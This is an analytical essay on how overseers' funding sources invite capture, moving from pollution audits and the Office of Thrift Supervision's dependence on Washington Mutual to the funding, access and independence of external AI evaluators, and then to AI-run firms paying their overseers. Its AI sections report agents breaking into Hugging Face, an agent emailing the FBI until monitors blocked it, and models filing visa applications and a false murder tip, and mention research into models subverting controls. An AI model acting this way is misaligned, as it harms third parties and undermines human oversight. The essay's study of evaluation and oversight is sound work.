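The Gujarat reform worked partly because someone else could repeat a pollution reading a few days later and get close to the right answer. Ratings of complicated bonds are harder to check this way, because a second analyst can only offer another opinion and may make the same mistake as the first. If a bonus depended on their agreement, each analyst would have a reason to guess what the other would say, the problem Plosser and Santos foresaw with banks' risk estimates. Waiting for a default takes years, and one default doesn't prove that the rating was unreasonable.

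Random assignment is easier to apply to complex judgments because it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. But a new auditor may need months to understand a large company's accounts, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in such cases. The regulator could also draw from a pool of suitable specialists, as FINRA now does when brokers ask to have complaints deleted.

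Unconscious bias may be a bigger problem for complex judgments. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argue that even a little ambiguity is enough to bias a judgment, and a drug review or an aircraft safety assessment involves far more ambiguity than a pollution reading. If so, taking away the client's choice of assessor could matter most where it is hardest to design rewards for accuracy.

Duflo and colleagues expected less false reporting at Gujarat's larger plants, which use engineering colleges as auditors, because the colleges are mostly nonprofit and have less to gain from pleasing clients, but they had no data on those audits. They also warned that their results might weaken after the two years they studied, for instance if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

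## When does reliance on a few payers signal capture?

Payer concentration is the degree to which an overseer's revenue comes from a few payers, and it is easy to calculate from a list of payments. It shows how much an overseer could lose by annoying a payer. A garage that fails a car at inspection loses one small customer, but an overseer with three clients could lose half its income over a single harsh report. Other evidence is needed to show whether the overseer has gone easy on anyone to avoid such a loss.

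### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is the largest payer's share of revenue. Another is the sum of every payer's squared share, which lies between 0 and 1. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the effective number of payers, the number of equal payers that would produce the same sum.

If an overseer has 100 equal payers, their squared shares sum to 100 × 0.01², or 0.01, and the effective number of payers is 1/0.01, or 100. If it has three payers with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the squared shares sum to 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.38, and the effective number is 1/0.38, or about 2.6.

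These figures do not distinguish a mandatory levy from a contract that the client can cancel. Suppose the 50 percent payer owes a levy and the other two have contracts. The two clients then supply 60 and 40 percent of discretionary revenue, which is half of the total. The squares of those shares sum to 0.52, which gives 1.9 effective discretionary payers. If the largest payer has the contract and the other two owe a levy, there is only one.

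| Overseer | Largest payer's share of discretionary revenue | Sum of squares | Effective payers | Most that one payer can withdraw, as a share of all revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equal payers, all on contracts | 1% | 0.01 | 100 | 1% |
| Three payers, all on contracts | 50% | 0.38 | 2.6 | 50% |
| Three payers, largest owes a levy | 60% | 0.52 | 1.9 | 30% |
| Three payers, only the largest has a contract | 100% | 1 | 1 | 50% |
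| Three payers, all owe a levy | None | None | None | 0% |

The last column matters most. Discretionary revenue is more concentrated in the third row than in the second, but the overseer is less vulnerable because no single payer can take away more than 30 percent of its income. If a firm owes half of an overseer's budget as a levy, it can only lobby the legislature to cut the levy, which takes longer than cancelling a contract and may fail.

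### The thrift regulator and its largest bank

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) is the best-known case of a public regulator that depended heavily on one firm. Congress created it in 1989 to charter and supervise thrifts, which are banks that mostly make home loans. The largest thrift it supervised, Washington Mutual (WaMu), failed in September 2008 with $307 billion in assets. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that WaMu paid the OTS at least $30 million a year from 2003 to 2008, or 12 to 15 percent of the agency's revenue.

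An overseer can have dozens of effective payers and still have a strong reason to keep one of them. The OTS's funding would not have looked especially concentrated by the other measure. It oversaw about 765 thrifts in 2009. If WaMu supplied 15 percent of the revenue and the other thrifts split the rest equally, the OTS had about 43 effective payers. The true number was lower because thrifts differ in size, but it was at least about seven if no other thrift paid more than WaMu.

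Eric Thorson, the Treasury's inspector general, told the Senate that OTS examiners had reported poor underwriting and weak risk controls at WaMu since at least 2003 (*Statement of the Honorable Eric M. Thorson*, 2010). In 2005 they warned that market conditions might be hiding higher credit risk. About 73 percent of WaMu's option adjustable-rate mortgages, which let borrowers make very low payments at first, went to people who stated their income without documenting it. In 2007 WaMu had 14 employees overseeing more than 34,000 outside mortgage brokers.

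The OTS nevertheless gave WaMu an overall rating of 2, or "fundamentally sound", every year from 2001 to 2007. It accepted management's assurances that it would fix the problems and took no enforcement action over the bank's safety until 2008, after large losses had begun. Thorson described the two actions it then took as very weak. The OTS detected more than 500 "serious deficiencies" at WaMu between 2004 and 2008, according to The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* (2011).

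Senator Carl Levin, who led the investigation, called the fee relationship a "clear conflict of interest", InvestmentNews' *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu* reported. His most quoted evidence was a May 2007 email in which the OTS director, John Reich, said he was having lunch with WaMu's chief executive. Financial Planning's *Wamu Policing Slammed* quotes Reich as writing, "He's my largest constituent, asset-wise." Reich told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that "constituent" was a habit of speech from his years working on Capitol Hill. His explanation is plausible, and the email mentions assets rather than fees.

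The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), WaMu's secondary regulator, is a more useful comparison. According to The Regulatory Review, the FDIC wanted to downgrade the bank, and the OTS repeatedly tried to stop it. The FDIC also charges the banks it insures, but WaMu couldn't escape those charges by changing its main regulator. The regulator that could lose WaMu's fees was the more lenient of the two. But the FDIC would also have had to cover insured deposits if WaMu failed, which gave it a reason to be strict unrelated to its funding.

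### How much of this was due to fees?

WaMu's fees were worth more to the OTS than its share of revenue suggests, because supervising the bank cost much less than the bank paid. The OTS spent just over 31,000 hours examining WaMu in 2007, about the work of 15 full-time employees. Even at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2026 rate of $337 an hour, which includes overheads, those hours would have cost about $10.4 million. Examination hours may leave out some work at headquarters, but most of the $30 million WaMu paid probably helped pay to supervise other thrifts. If WaMu had left, the OTS would have lost much more in fees than it saved in costs.

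Other evidence suggests that the OTS would have been slow to act anyway. Thorson's office had reviewed 18 failed institutions, including banks supervised by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), and found "time and time again" that both agencies had seen warning signs and done too little about them. WaMu was the OTS's largest thrift, so every other thrift in those reviews paid the agency less. If the OTS was just as slow to act on those thrifts, WaMu's share of its revenue does little to explain the delay. Someone quoted in the Senate report attributed the OTS's tolerance to a belief in self-regulation, which an agency could hold regardless of who funded it.

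Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act, and in 2011 the OCC and the FDIC took over its banks, whatever their condition. Under the new supervisors, those banks became more likely to recognize losses on troubled loans. This is good evidence that the OTS had been lenient, because the banks didn't choose the change. It is weaker evidence that fees caused the leniency, since the OCC also charges the banks it supervises. WaMu had stopped paying the OTS three years earlier, so its fees can't directly explain the leniency that the new supervisors corrected.

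### Could a large bank really leave?

The OTS's fees were compulsory for any thrift, but a thrift could become another kind of bank. Countrywide, a mortgage lender with about $200 billion in assets at its height, did the opposite in March 2007. It gave up the national bank charter that had put it under the OCC and became a thrift under the OTS. Its arrival would have reduced WaMu's share of OTS revenue and made the agency look less dependent on one payer, just as a large bank was showing how easily it could change regulators.

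Rosen (2005), in *Switching primary federal regulators*, notes that such a switch typically takes only 15 to 30 days. His figures also show that losing one bank can affect two agencies differently. When Chase Manhattan chose a state charter after a merger in 1995, the OCC lost fees worth 2 percent of its budget. When Chase's successor, JPMorgan Chase, went back to a national charter in 2004, New York's banking department lost 27 percent of its revenue.

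The Center for Responsible Lending's *Neglect and Inaction* claimed that the OTS and the OCC avoided actions that might make a bank switch regulators. McCoy (2009) told the Senate that lenders and regulators had become locked in a race to the bottom, which America's fragmented system of regulation made worse.

Rosen (2003), in *Is Three a Crowd?*, tested this idea on commercial banks, which made 2,298 changes of federal regulator between 1977 and 2003. If regulators were attracting banks by tolerating risk, banks that switched should have failed more often. Within five years, 1.46 percent of the switchers failed, compared with the 1.82 percent he predicted from their accounts, a difference that could be due to chance. Their return on assets rose by about a tenth on average, but the whole gain came from banks that switched from 1992 onwards, whose return rose by about a fifth. Rosen concludes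 that competition between regulators was mostly beneficial. Managers said they had switched to gain new powers, save on compliance or expand more easily. Rosen also finds evidence that switching let banks escape examiners who wanted a "quiet life" and who discouraged any change that would make their work harder.

One of Rosen's results points the other way, with banks that switched after 1991 failing more often than other banks with similar accounts. He attributes this to their higher profits, which led the model to predict unusually few failures. But only 0.17 percent of these banks failed within five years, or about two in roughly 1,000 switches, so the test could easily have missed a harmful effect. His failure data also end in 2004, before the financial crisis, and exclude thrifts.

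Rosen's test also can't detect a bank's successful threat to leave. If a regulator drops a demand because a bank might leave, the bank stays and isn't counted among those that switched. Comparing all the banks under strict and lenient supervisors avoids this problem. Agarwal and colleagues found more bank failures in states whose supervisors were more lenient than federal ones, although states differ in many other ways that could affect failure rates.

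Whether competition between regulators weakens supervision remains disputed. Calomiris (2009) found no convincing evidence of a race to the bottom and little more evidence that competition is beneficial. The Cato Institute's *Don't Blame Competition Between Regulators* points out that the British bank Northern Rock failed even though it could not choose its regulator. Banks can therefore fail without regulatory competition, but competition could still have made American supervision worse. Wack's *Regulatory competition is hot again* reports that regulators were competing for banks again roughly a decade after the crisis.

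### Limits on a client's share

A rating agency has more than 10 effective payers if each client provides less than the American limit of 10 percent of its revenue. Washington Mutual provided more than 10 percent of the Office of Thrift Supervision's revenue, but a public regulator can't turn away its largest bank the way a rating agency must turn away a client over the limit.

A fixed percentage limit on revenue from any one client is harder on small agencies. A new agency with $2 million in revenue reaches the limit with a client that pays $200,000, while the same fee would be a tiny share of a large agency's revenue. The limit could therefore protect the dominant agencies from competitors that are still finding customers.

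A limit for the whole firm can also miss dependence within it. Suppose an audit firm earns $1 billion a year, of which $5 million, or 0.5 percent, comes from one client. That $5 million is 12.5 percent of the revenue of an office that earns $40 million, and half the revenue of a partner who brings in $10 million. Enron was a small client for Arthur Andersen as a whole, but not for the partner who ran its audit.

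### Does a larger client get easier treatment?

An overseer loses more if a large client leaves, but it may also suffer more if that client collapses after a favorable report. Suppose a client pays $5 million and a scandal would cost the overseer $200 million in other business. Keeping the client through leniency is profitable only if it raises the chance of a scandal by less than 2.5 percentage points. If the client pays $50 million and the cost of a scandal stays the same, the limit rises to 25 points. If the cost of a scandal also grows tenfold, the limit returns to 2.5 points, and the overseer has no more incentive to be lenient with the larger client than with the smaller one.

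Studies of credit ratings mostly suggest that the client's money matters more than this extra caution, as agencies seem to have favored their most valuable clients. Auditors look different. Those who earned more from selling other services to a struggling client were no less willing to warn that it might fail. Auditors' concern for their reputation could explain this, but so could a weak measure of how much the client mattered to the person who signed the audit.

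The OTS nearly doubled its examination hours at WaMu, its largest payer, between 2003 and 2007, but it was lenient in leaving the bank's rating unchanged. Measuring only the effort an overseer puts into its largest payer could therefore mislead about how strict it is.

### False alarms

Some overseers have few payers because they oversee few firms. If an industry consists of four equal firms, a levy based on size gives the overseer four effective payers, however strict it is. A payer that supplies 40 percent of the revenue but accounts for only 10 percent of the industry is more suspicious, because its size doesn't explain its share of the revenue. Even then, the firm may be paying more because it is in poor condition and needs more supervision. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), for example, based its fees on each thrift's condition and complexity as well as its size.

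An agency funded entirely by taxpayers effectively has one payer, the legislature, so it gets the worst possible score. That score is a reason to worry about political pressure, but it does not show whether industry controls the agency.

### What a list of payments can miss

Payers with different names may have the same owner. Ten equal payers count as 10 effective payers, but if one company owns six of them, its share is 60 percent and the effective number falls to 2.5. American banking has many such groups. Rosen found that 16 percent of banks that switched regulators had a parent whose main bank held a different kind of charter, compared with only 5 percent of banks that never switched. He thinks the parents wanted to deal with fewer regulators. If so, each parent was deciding for several fee-paying banks at once.

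Companies with separate owners can also act together. Drug companies pay the FDA thousands of fees, but they negotiate the terms through a few trade associations, so the largest payer's share would greatly understate the industry's bargaining power when the law authorizing the fees comes up for renewal.

A donor can have a hidden stake in the overseen firm. For example, a charity might supply 40 percent of an overseer's income and hold most of its endowment in shares of a company the overseer inspects. The company would not appear on the list of payers. To find the connection, someone would have to check where the charity invests its money and who controls its grants.

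Payment in kind is also easy to overlook. WaMu kept a database of its regulators' criticisms and its own responses, and the OTS came to rely largely on that database instead of keeping separate records, which the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations called a unique departure from the agency's usual practice. The database would add nothing to WaMu's share of OTS revenue, but it made the OTS depend on the bank to track whether the bank had fixed its problems. An overseer that accepts free staff, software or equipment could at least estimate their replacement cost and add it to the giver's share.

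### From concentration to a warning

Reliance on a few payers is more worrying if the largest can leave quickly and the overseer couldn't easily manage without it. An overseer with a year's spending in reserve could cover the loss of a payer that provides 15 percent of its income for more than six years without cutting costs. One with a month's spending in reserve would have to start cutting after about seven months. The risk is also greater if the official who sets the payer's rating has to balance the budget, because that official has a direct reason to avoid losing the payer.

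Reliance on a few payers doesn't show capture unless the overseer's decisions also favor them. One test is whether the overseer, after first reporting a serious problem, takes longer to act on problems at firms that supply more of its revenue. Large firms are also more complicated, which could explain a delay. The best comparison would be between similar large banks that supply very different shares of their regulators' budgets, such as Chase under the OCC and JPMorgan Chase under New York's banking department. If regulators acted more slowly only when the bank's payments were hard to replace, size and complexity alone couldn't explain the delay.

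## Who pays for and staffs independent checks on AI developers?

The companies that build the most capable AI models do most of their own safety testing. Outside groups have tested some models before release since the launch of GPT-4 in 2023, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also let a few outsiders work on site. An embedded evaluator is an assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems or records. Some embedded evaluators take no payment from the company, so they seem less compromised than a rating agency. But they see only what the company agrees to show them, and the company decides whether to invite them back.

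### Few evaluators and few funders

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a few specialized private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies, including the UK's AI Security Institute. These organizations mostly test what a model can do rather than how its developer manages risks, and they depend on the developer's goodwill.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the evaluator and its funders. System cards are the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 percent were internal. The other 166 or so, roughly two per card, were external, and the same outside evaluators recur across developers. Some of these evaluators receive money from the developers they help evaluate. A small set of foundations, companies and governments supplies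 most of the funding, which is more concentrated than chance would explain.

Chance is a weak benchmark, however, because donors who care about AI safety will naturally support the same few specialists. The count also gives a quick test the same weight as a month's work, and it covers only evaluations that companies chose to cite and funding that someone disclosed. Like other measures of payer concentration, it can't show which funders could easily withdraw their money.

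Evaluators are funded in different ways. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI systems' abilities and risks, has said in the past that it accepted free model access and computing credits from AI companies but no payment for its evaluations. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, has investors. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic has partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to set up a full-service evaluation practice, and warns that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the independence of the practice's work.

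Staff and time are also scarce. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two of them from METR. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had six days on site in total and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. More money might have paid for more researchers, but OpenAI decided how long they could stay.

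### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors.

Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them. METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's own tests would catch problems such as deception. Goodfire will monitor training runs and help fix what goes wrong.

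Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and desks. This support has value, but Transluce can't spend it on salaries, so losing it would end the project without threatening the organization.

Goodfire is harder to classify. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but its owners could gain far more from a sale at that price than from any assessment fee.

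OpenAI has much more control over scope and access than over the assessors' income. It must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which makes an unreasonable refusal more embarrassing for OpenAI.

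METR can set its own priorities within the training run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavorable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may speak to. If any other employee approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be told before they have a substantive conversation, so such an employee could not share bad news without the company knowing that they wanted to talk. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but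 it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem able to interview staff. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no common standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce, one of the assessors, says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

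OpenAI has legitimate reasons for some of these limits. AI companies fear that evaluators will pass their secrets to rivals, and an assessor who reads every internal message could learn a lot that has nothing to do with safety. These concerns justify security checks and limits on copying. They are a weaker reason to let OpenAI choose who is interviewed, because an interviewer already bound to secrecy poses much the same risk whichever employee they speak to.

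OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". If the cool off periods delay an assessor's move to the company, they could reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but long ones could also discourage good people from becoming assessors.

### Three dismissed researchers

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. The researchers say the new terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants, and consider them a retreat from Altman's promise.

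One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these talks were necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a reasonable confidentiality rule, and their dismissal may still deter others from talking to assessors. Former employees in a dispute with the company also have reasons to judge it harshly. But Balesni's complaint about access doesn't depend on why he was fired, because the published terms give assessors less access than employees. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress extended whistleblower protection to aircraft manufacturers' employees. Similar protection for anyone who speaks to an approved assessor would help, as long as it also covered employees the company hadn't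 selected.

### How much evidence can the public see?

Anthropic made its own pledge of employee-level access in September, shortly before Altman's. METR staff already had access by then, and from August 12 to October 29 they studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German republication of METR's report, describes interviews and unprecedented access to internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models.

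METR had substantial access and used it to study a question that matters to the whole industry. But the assessment began a month before the pledge and ran for a fixed period, so it is good evidence that Anthropic will open its records for a particular project and much weaker evidence that it will keep evaluators in place permanently.

METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

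The right to describe redactions varies between projects. Earlier that summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

| Project | What the company may keep out of the public report | What the evaluator may say about it |
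|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | Sensitive information, from a report that is already only a summary | Cannot independently disclose the redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it |
| Apollo at OpenAI, four months | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but not merely because it is unfavorable | How the redactions affect the conclusions |
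| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from December | Intellectual property and other non-public information, plus all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

The later agreements are better for readers, because a report with acknowledged gaps misleads them less than one that appears complete. Still, readers can't check a conclusion whose main evidence is secret. Transluce's full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which is outside OpenAI's management but belongs to the foundation behind the company. A government agency or a second evaluator could read any of these reports in full and state publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions. This would protect trade secrets nearly as well, and the public would have two judgments to rely on instead of one.

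The rule on internal-only models is the most restrictive in the table. Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so the ban covers some of the systems the public knows least about.

### AEF-1 and its gaps

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organizations, has written AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluation. It covers access to models, payment that depends on the result, and when evaluators should withdraw from a project, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). An evaluator must state that the developer had no organizational or financial control over it and disclose potential conflicts of interest. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

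The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the standard makes compromised evaluations look independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the first of his two articles, maps the ties between AI companies, charities and the forum's members. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the head of one member organization, Guidelight, had been a policy adviser at OpenAI and a program director at a philanthropic fund. Bak-Coleman made the map with extensive help from AI and invites corrections.

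People involved in the forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1, which led him to write *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). His clearest objection is about employment. The question in AEF-1 is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors, so someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

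When METR assessed Anthropic, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR appears to have told readers more than the question required. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts could also cover job talks, but a specific question would be harder to overlook. Some analysts at rating agencies favored companies they were about to join, and disclosure may not remove that kind of bias. Taking the evaluator off the project would have been safer, if METR had someone else who could do the work.

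Bak-Coleman's second objection is that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. If a donor held $1 billion in a developer's shares and gave an evaluator $5 million a year, a harsh report that cut the share price by 1 percent would cost the donor $10 million, twice the annual gift. The evaluator could notice this without the donor saying anything. But a donor could also want harsh reports, such as ones about a rival of a company they hold shares in. Bak-Coleman shows that such ties exist but doesn't show that they have changed a finding. Requiring evaluators to ask major donors about their stakes would take little effort.

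An assessor's financial ties to a developer's competitor can also create a conflict of interest. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but doesn't bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. Members with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but not vote.

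Future access is the hardest problem to fix with a checklist. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details, so OpenAI can read the first report before it finally commits to the second. Transluce receives no fee, but it could lose the access its research depends on. This gives OpenAI the same kind of power that a client has over an auditor who hopes to be rehired. Agreeing in advance on the dates and access for both assessments would remove much of the pressure.

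### Who chooses under the new laws?

Six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said its November agreements supported its commitments under the accord.

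Several legislatures have considered a more formal system, in which the government licenses private bodies called independent verification organizations (IVOs) to check AI developers. The law professor Gillian Hadfield developed the underlying idea of regulatory markets, in which governments decide what level of safety they want and competing private regulators work out how to achieve it. Supporters argue that IVOs would understand the technology better than any government agency and could update their standards faster. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay the organizations that certify them.

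| Design | Status | Who chooses the assessor | Who typically pays | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | The company | Varies; Transluce takes no fee | No legal benefit |
| FRONTIER Act | A bill introduced in the House in July 2026 | The developer, among licensed IVOs | The developer | Compliance with a legal duty |
| Connecticut pilot | Law enacted in spring 2026 | The developer, among up to five approved IVOs | The developer | Help in court, but not full immunity |
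| California's SB 813 | Failed, according to AI Frontiers | The developer, among bodies accredited by the attorney general | The developer | A shield from tort liability |

The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire an IVO, which would report to federal overseers. This is stronger than the accord because a company couldn't avoid all scrutiny by inviting no one. But it could still choose a lenient IVO over a strict one.

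A legal benefit makes this choice more dangerous. A developer will value a certificate that protects it in court even if nobody believes the certificate, much as bond issuers want a high rating that satisfies a regulation. Suppose each of Connecticut's five IVOs has an independent 10 percent chance of certifying an unsafe system. A developer that could try all five would have a 41 percent chance of getting such a system certified. A ban on applying to several IVOs at once, like the EU's rule for medical devices, would limit such shopping.

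Connecticut limits the harm from lenient certifiers by letting a certificate help a developer in court without settling the case. An injured person can still try to show that the certifier missed something, and a court case may bring out evidence that a published report left out. SB 813 would have protected developers more, giving them more reason to look for a lenient certifier.

### Pooled funds, assigned auditors and insurance

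A pooled fund would collect money from every large developer and pay the evaluators. The sums needn't be large. If a skilled assessor costs $500,000 a year, Apollo's six people for four months would cost about $1 million, and a permanent staff of 200 would cost $100 million a year. The industry has only a few large developers, so the fund would depend on a few payers however it split the cost. The levy would have to be mandatory to stop any of them from withholding money, as American audit firms did in 2000 when they refused to pay for an investigation of themselves.

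Pooling the money would do little if developers still chose their assessors. Assigning assessors at random, as in the Gujarat experiment, would be harder for AI because few organizations have the skills and some would have to withdraw over conflicts of interest. A developer would also want to screen the assigned staff for security risks, as OpenAI does now. If it could reject people without giving reasons, it could gradually remove the toughest assessors, as brokerage firms do when they strike arbitrators from FINRA's lists. A public agency could prevent this by clearing assessors in advance and ruling on any objection.

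AI Frontiers favors compulsory liability insurance because an insurer that misjudges a developer's risk loses its own money. If a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion of insured harm, the expected loss is $100 million a year. An insurer that wrongly puts the chance at 0.5 percent might charge $50 million and lose an average of $50 million a year. The insurer therefore has good reason to inspect the developer carefully, and more to lose from a mistake than any certifier paid by the developer.

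The insurer's incentive depends on how much the policy covers. If it pays at most $1 billion, the same mistake costs the insurer only $5 million a year on average, but the harm to the public is just as large. The insurer would also have a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a claim. In that time, its managers could collect their bonuses and its lower premiums could draw customers away from more careful rivals. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the insurer, the threat of even larger losses gives it no more reason to be careful.

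Insurance would therefore work best for harms that are frequent enough to price and small enough to cover, such as an agent breaking into another company's systems. It would work less well for the loss-of-control risks that Apollo and METR study, which have little claims history. For those, an assessor whom the developer didn't choose would be more useful, but only if the assessor had a legal right to the evidence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings in their decisions. A levy could supply the resources, but guaranteeing access and stopping companies from ignoring the findings would require someone with the power to open the company's records and delay a release.

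## What would it signal if organizations run by AI financed their own overseers?

If AI systems make most of a company's decisions, including how it spends its money, its payments to the bodies that inspect or certify it might be routine fees. They might also be attempts to influence those bodies, made without anyone at the company requesting or noticing them. What such payments would signal can only be inferred from human institutions such as rating agencies and audit firms, because the AI-run organizations that exist are too few and too small to study.

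### AI-run firms so far

Two businesses run by AI, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, don't have much to spend on influencing anyone. The startup Andon Labs gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000 and a company credit card to open and run the shop with two human employees, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna made nearly all the decisions about design, stock and hiring. But people helped with the lease and permits, and Andon Labs remains the employees' legal employer, as SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports. The café, run by another AI, makes fewer than 10 sales on most days, and on many days the AI costs at least as much to run as the café takes in (Tuutti, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, 2026).

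Companies are still legally expected to have a person in charge. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced a bill in June 2026 to allow "non-human corporations", but CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* points out that each would need a human administrator. A Senate committee was still debating the bill in August, according to La Nación's *Senado*.

There seems to be no publicly documented case of an AI agent paying an overseer on its own initiative. Developers have given evaluators free model access and computing credits, but nobody has reported that an AI made those decisions.

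In the nearest cases, AI systems contacted or tried to contact government agencies without paying them, and none appears to have been trying to win over a regulator. An AI running a vending business at Anthropic tried to email the FBI about a $2 fee it thought was fraudulent, but the people monitoring it blocked the message, according to BGR's *An AI Chatbot Tried To Contact The FBI*. During tests, Anthropic's models also submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department and an invented murder tip to a website in Philadelphia, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). OpenAI's agents had unplanned contact with the websites of the SEC and the Census Bureau (The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*).

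### Why the money might matter

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Governments need citizens to work, pay taxes and staff the police and courts, which gives citizens influence even between elections. If AI does most of this work, that influence weakens. Companies that replace people with AI can then use their growing wealth to change the rules in their favour, which makes them wealthier still. This can happen without anyone planning it, if each company and government follows its own incentives.

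Kulveit and colleagues discuss taxes and lobbying, not payments to inspectors, but their argument can be extended to overseers. An overseer that gets most of its money from AI-run firms depends less on the people it protects. Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking how much AI systems spend unsupervised and AI's role in lobbying and financial regulation. It would make sense to track payments to overseers too.

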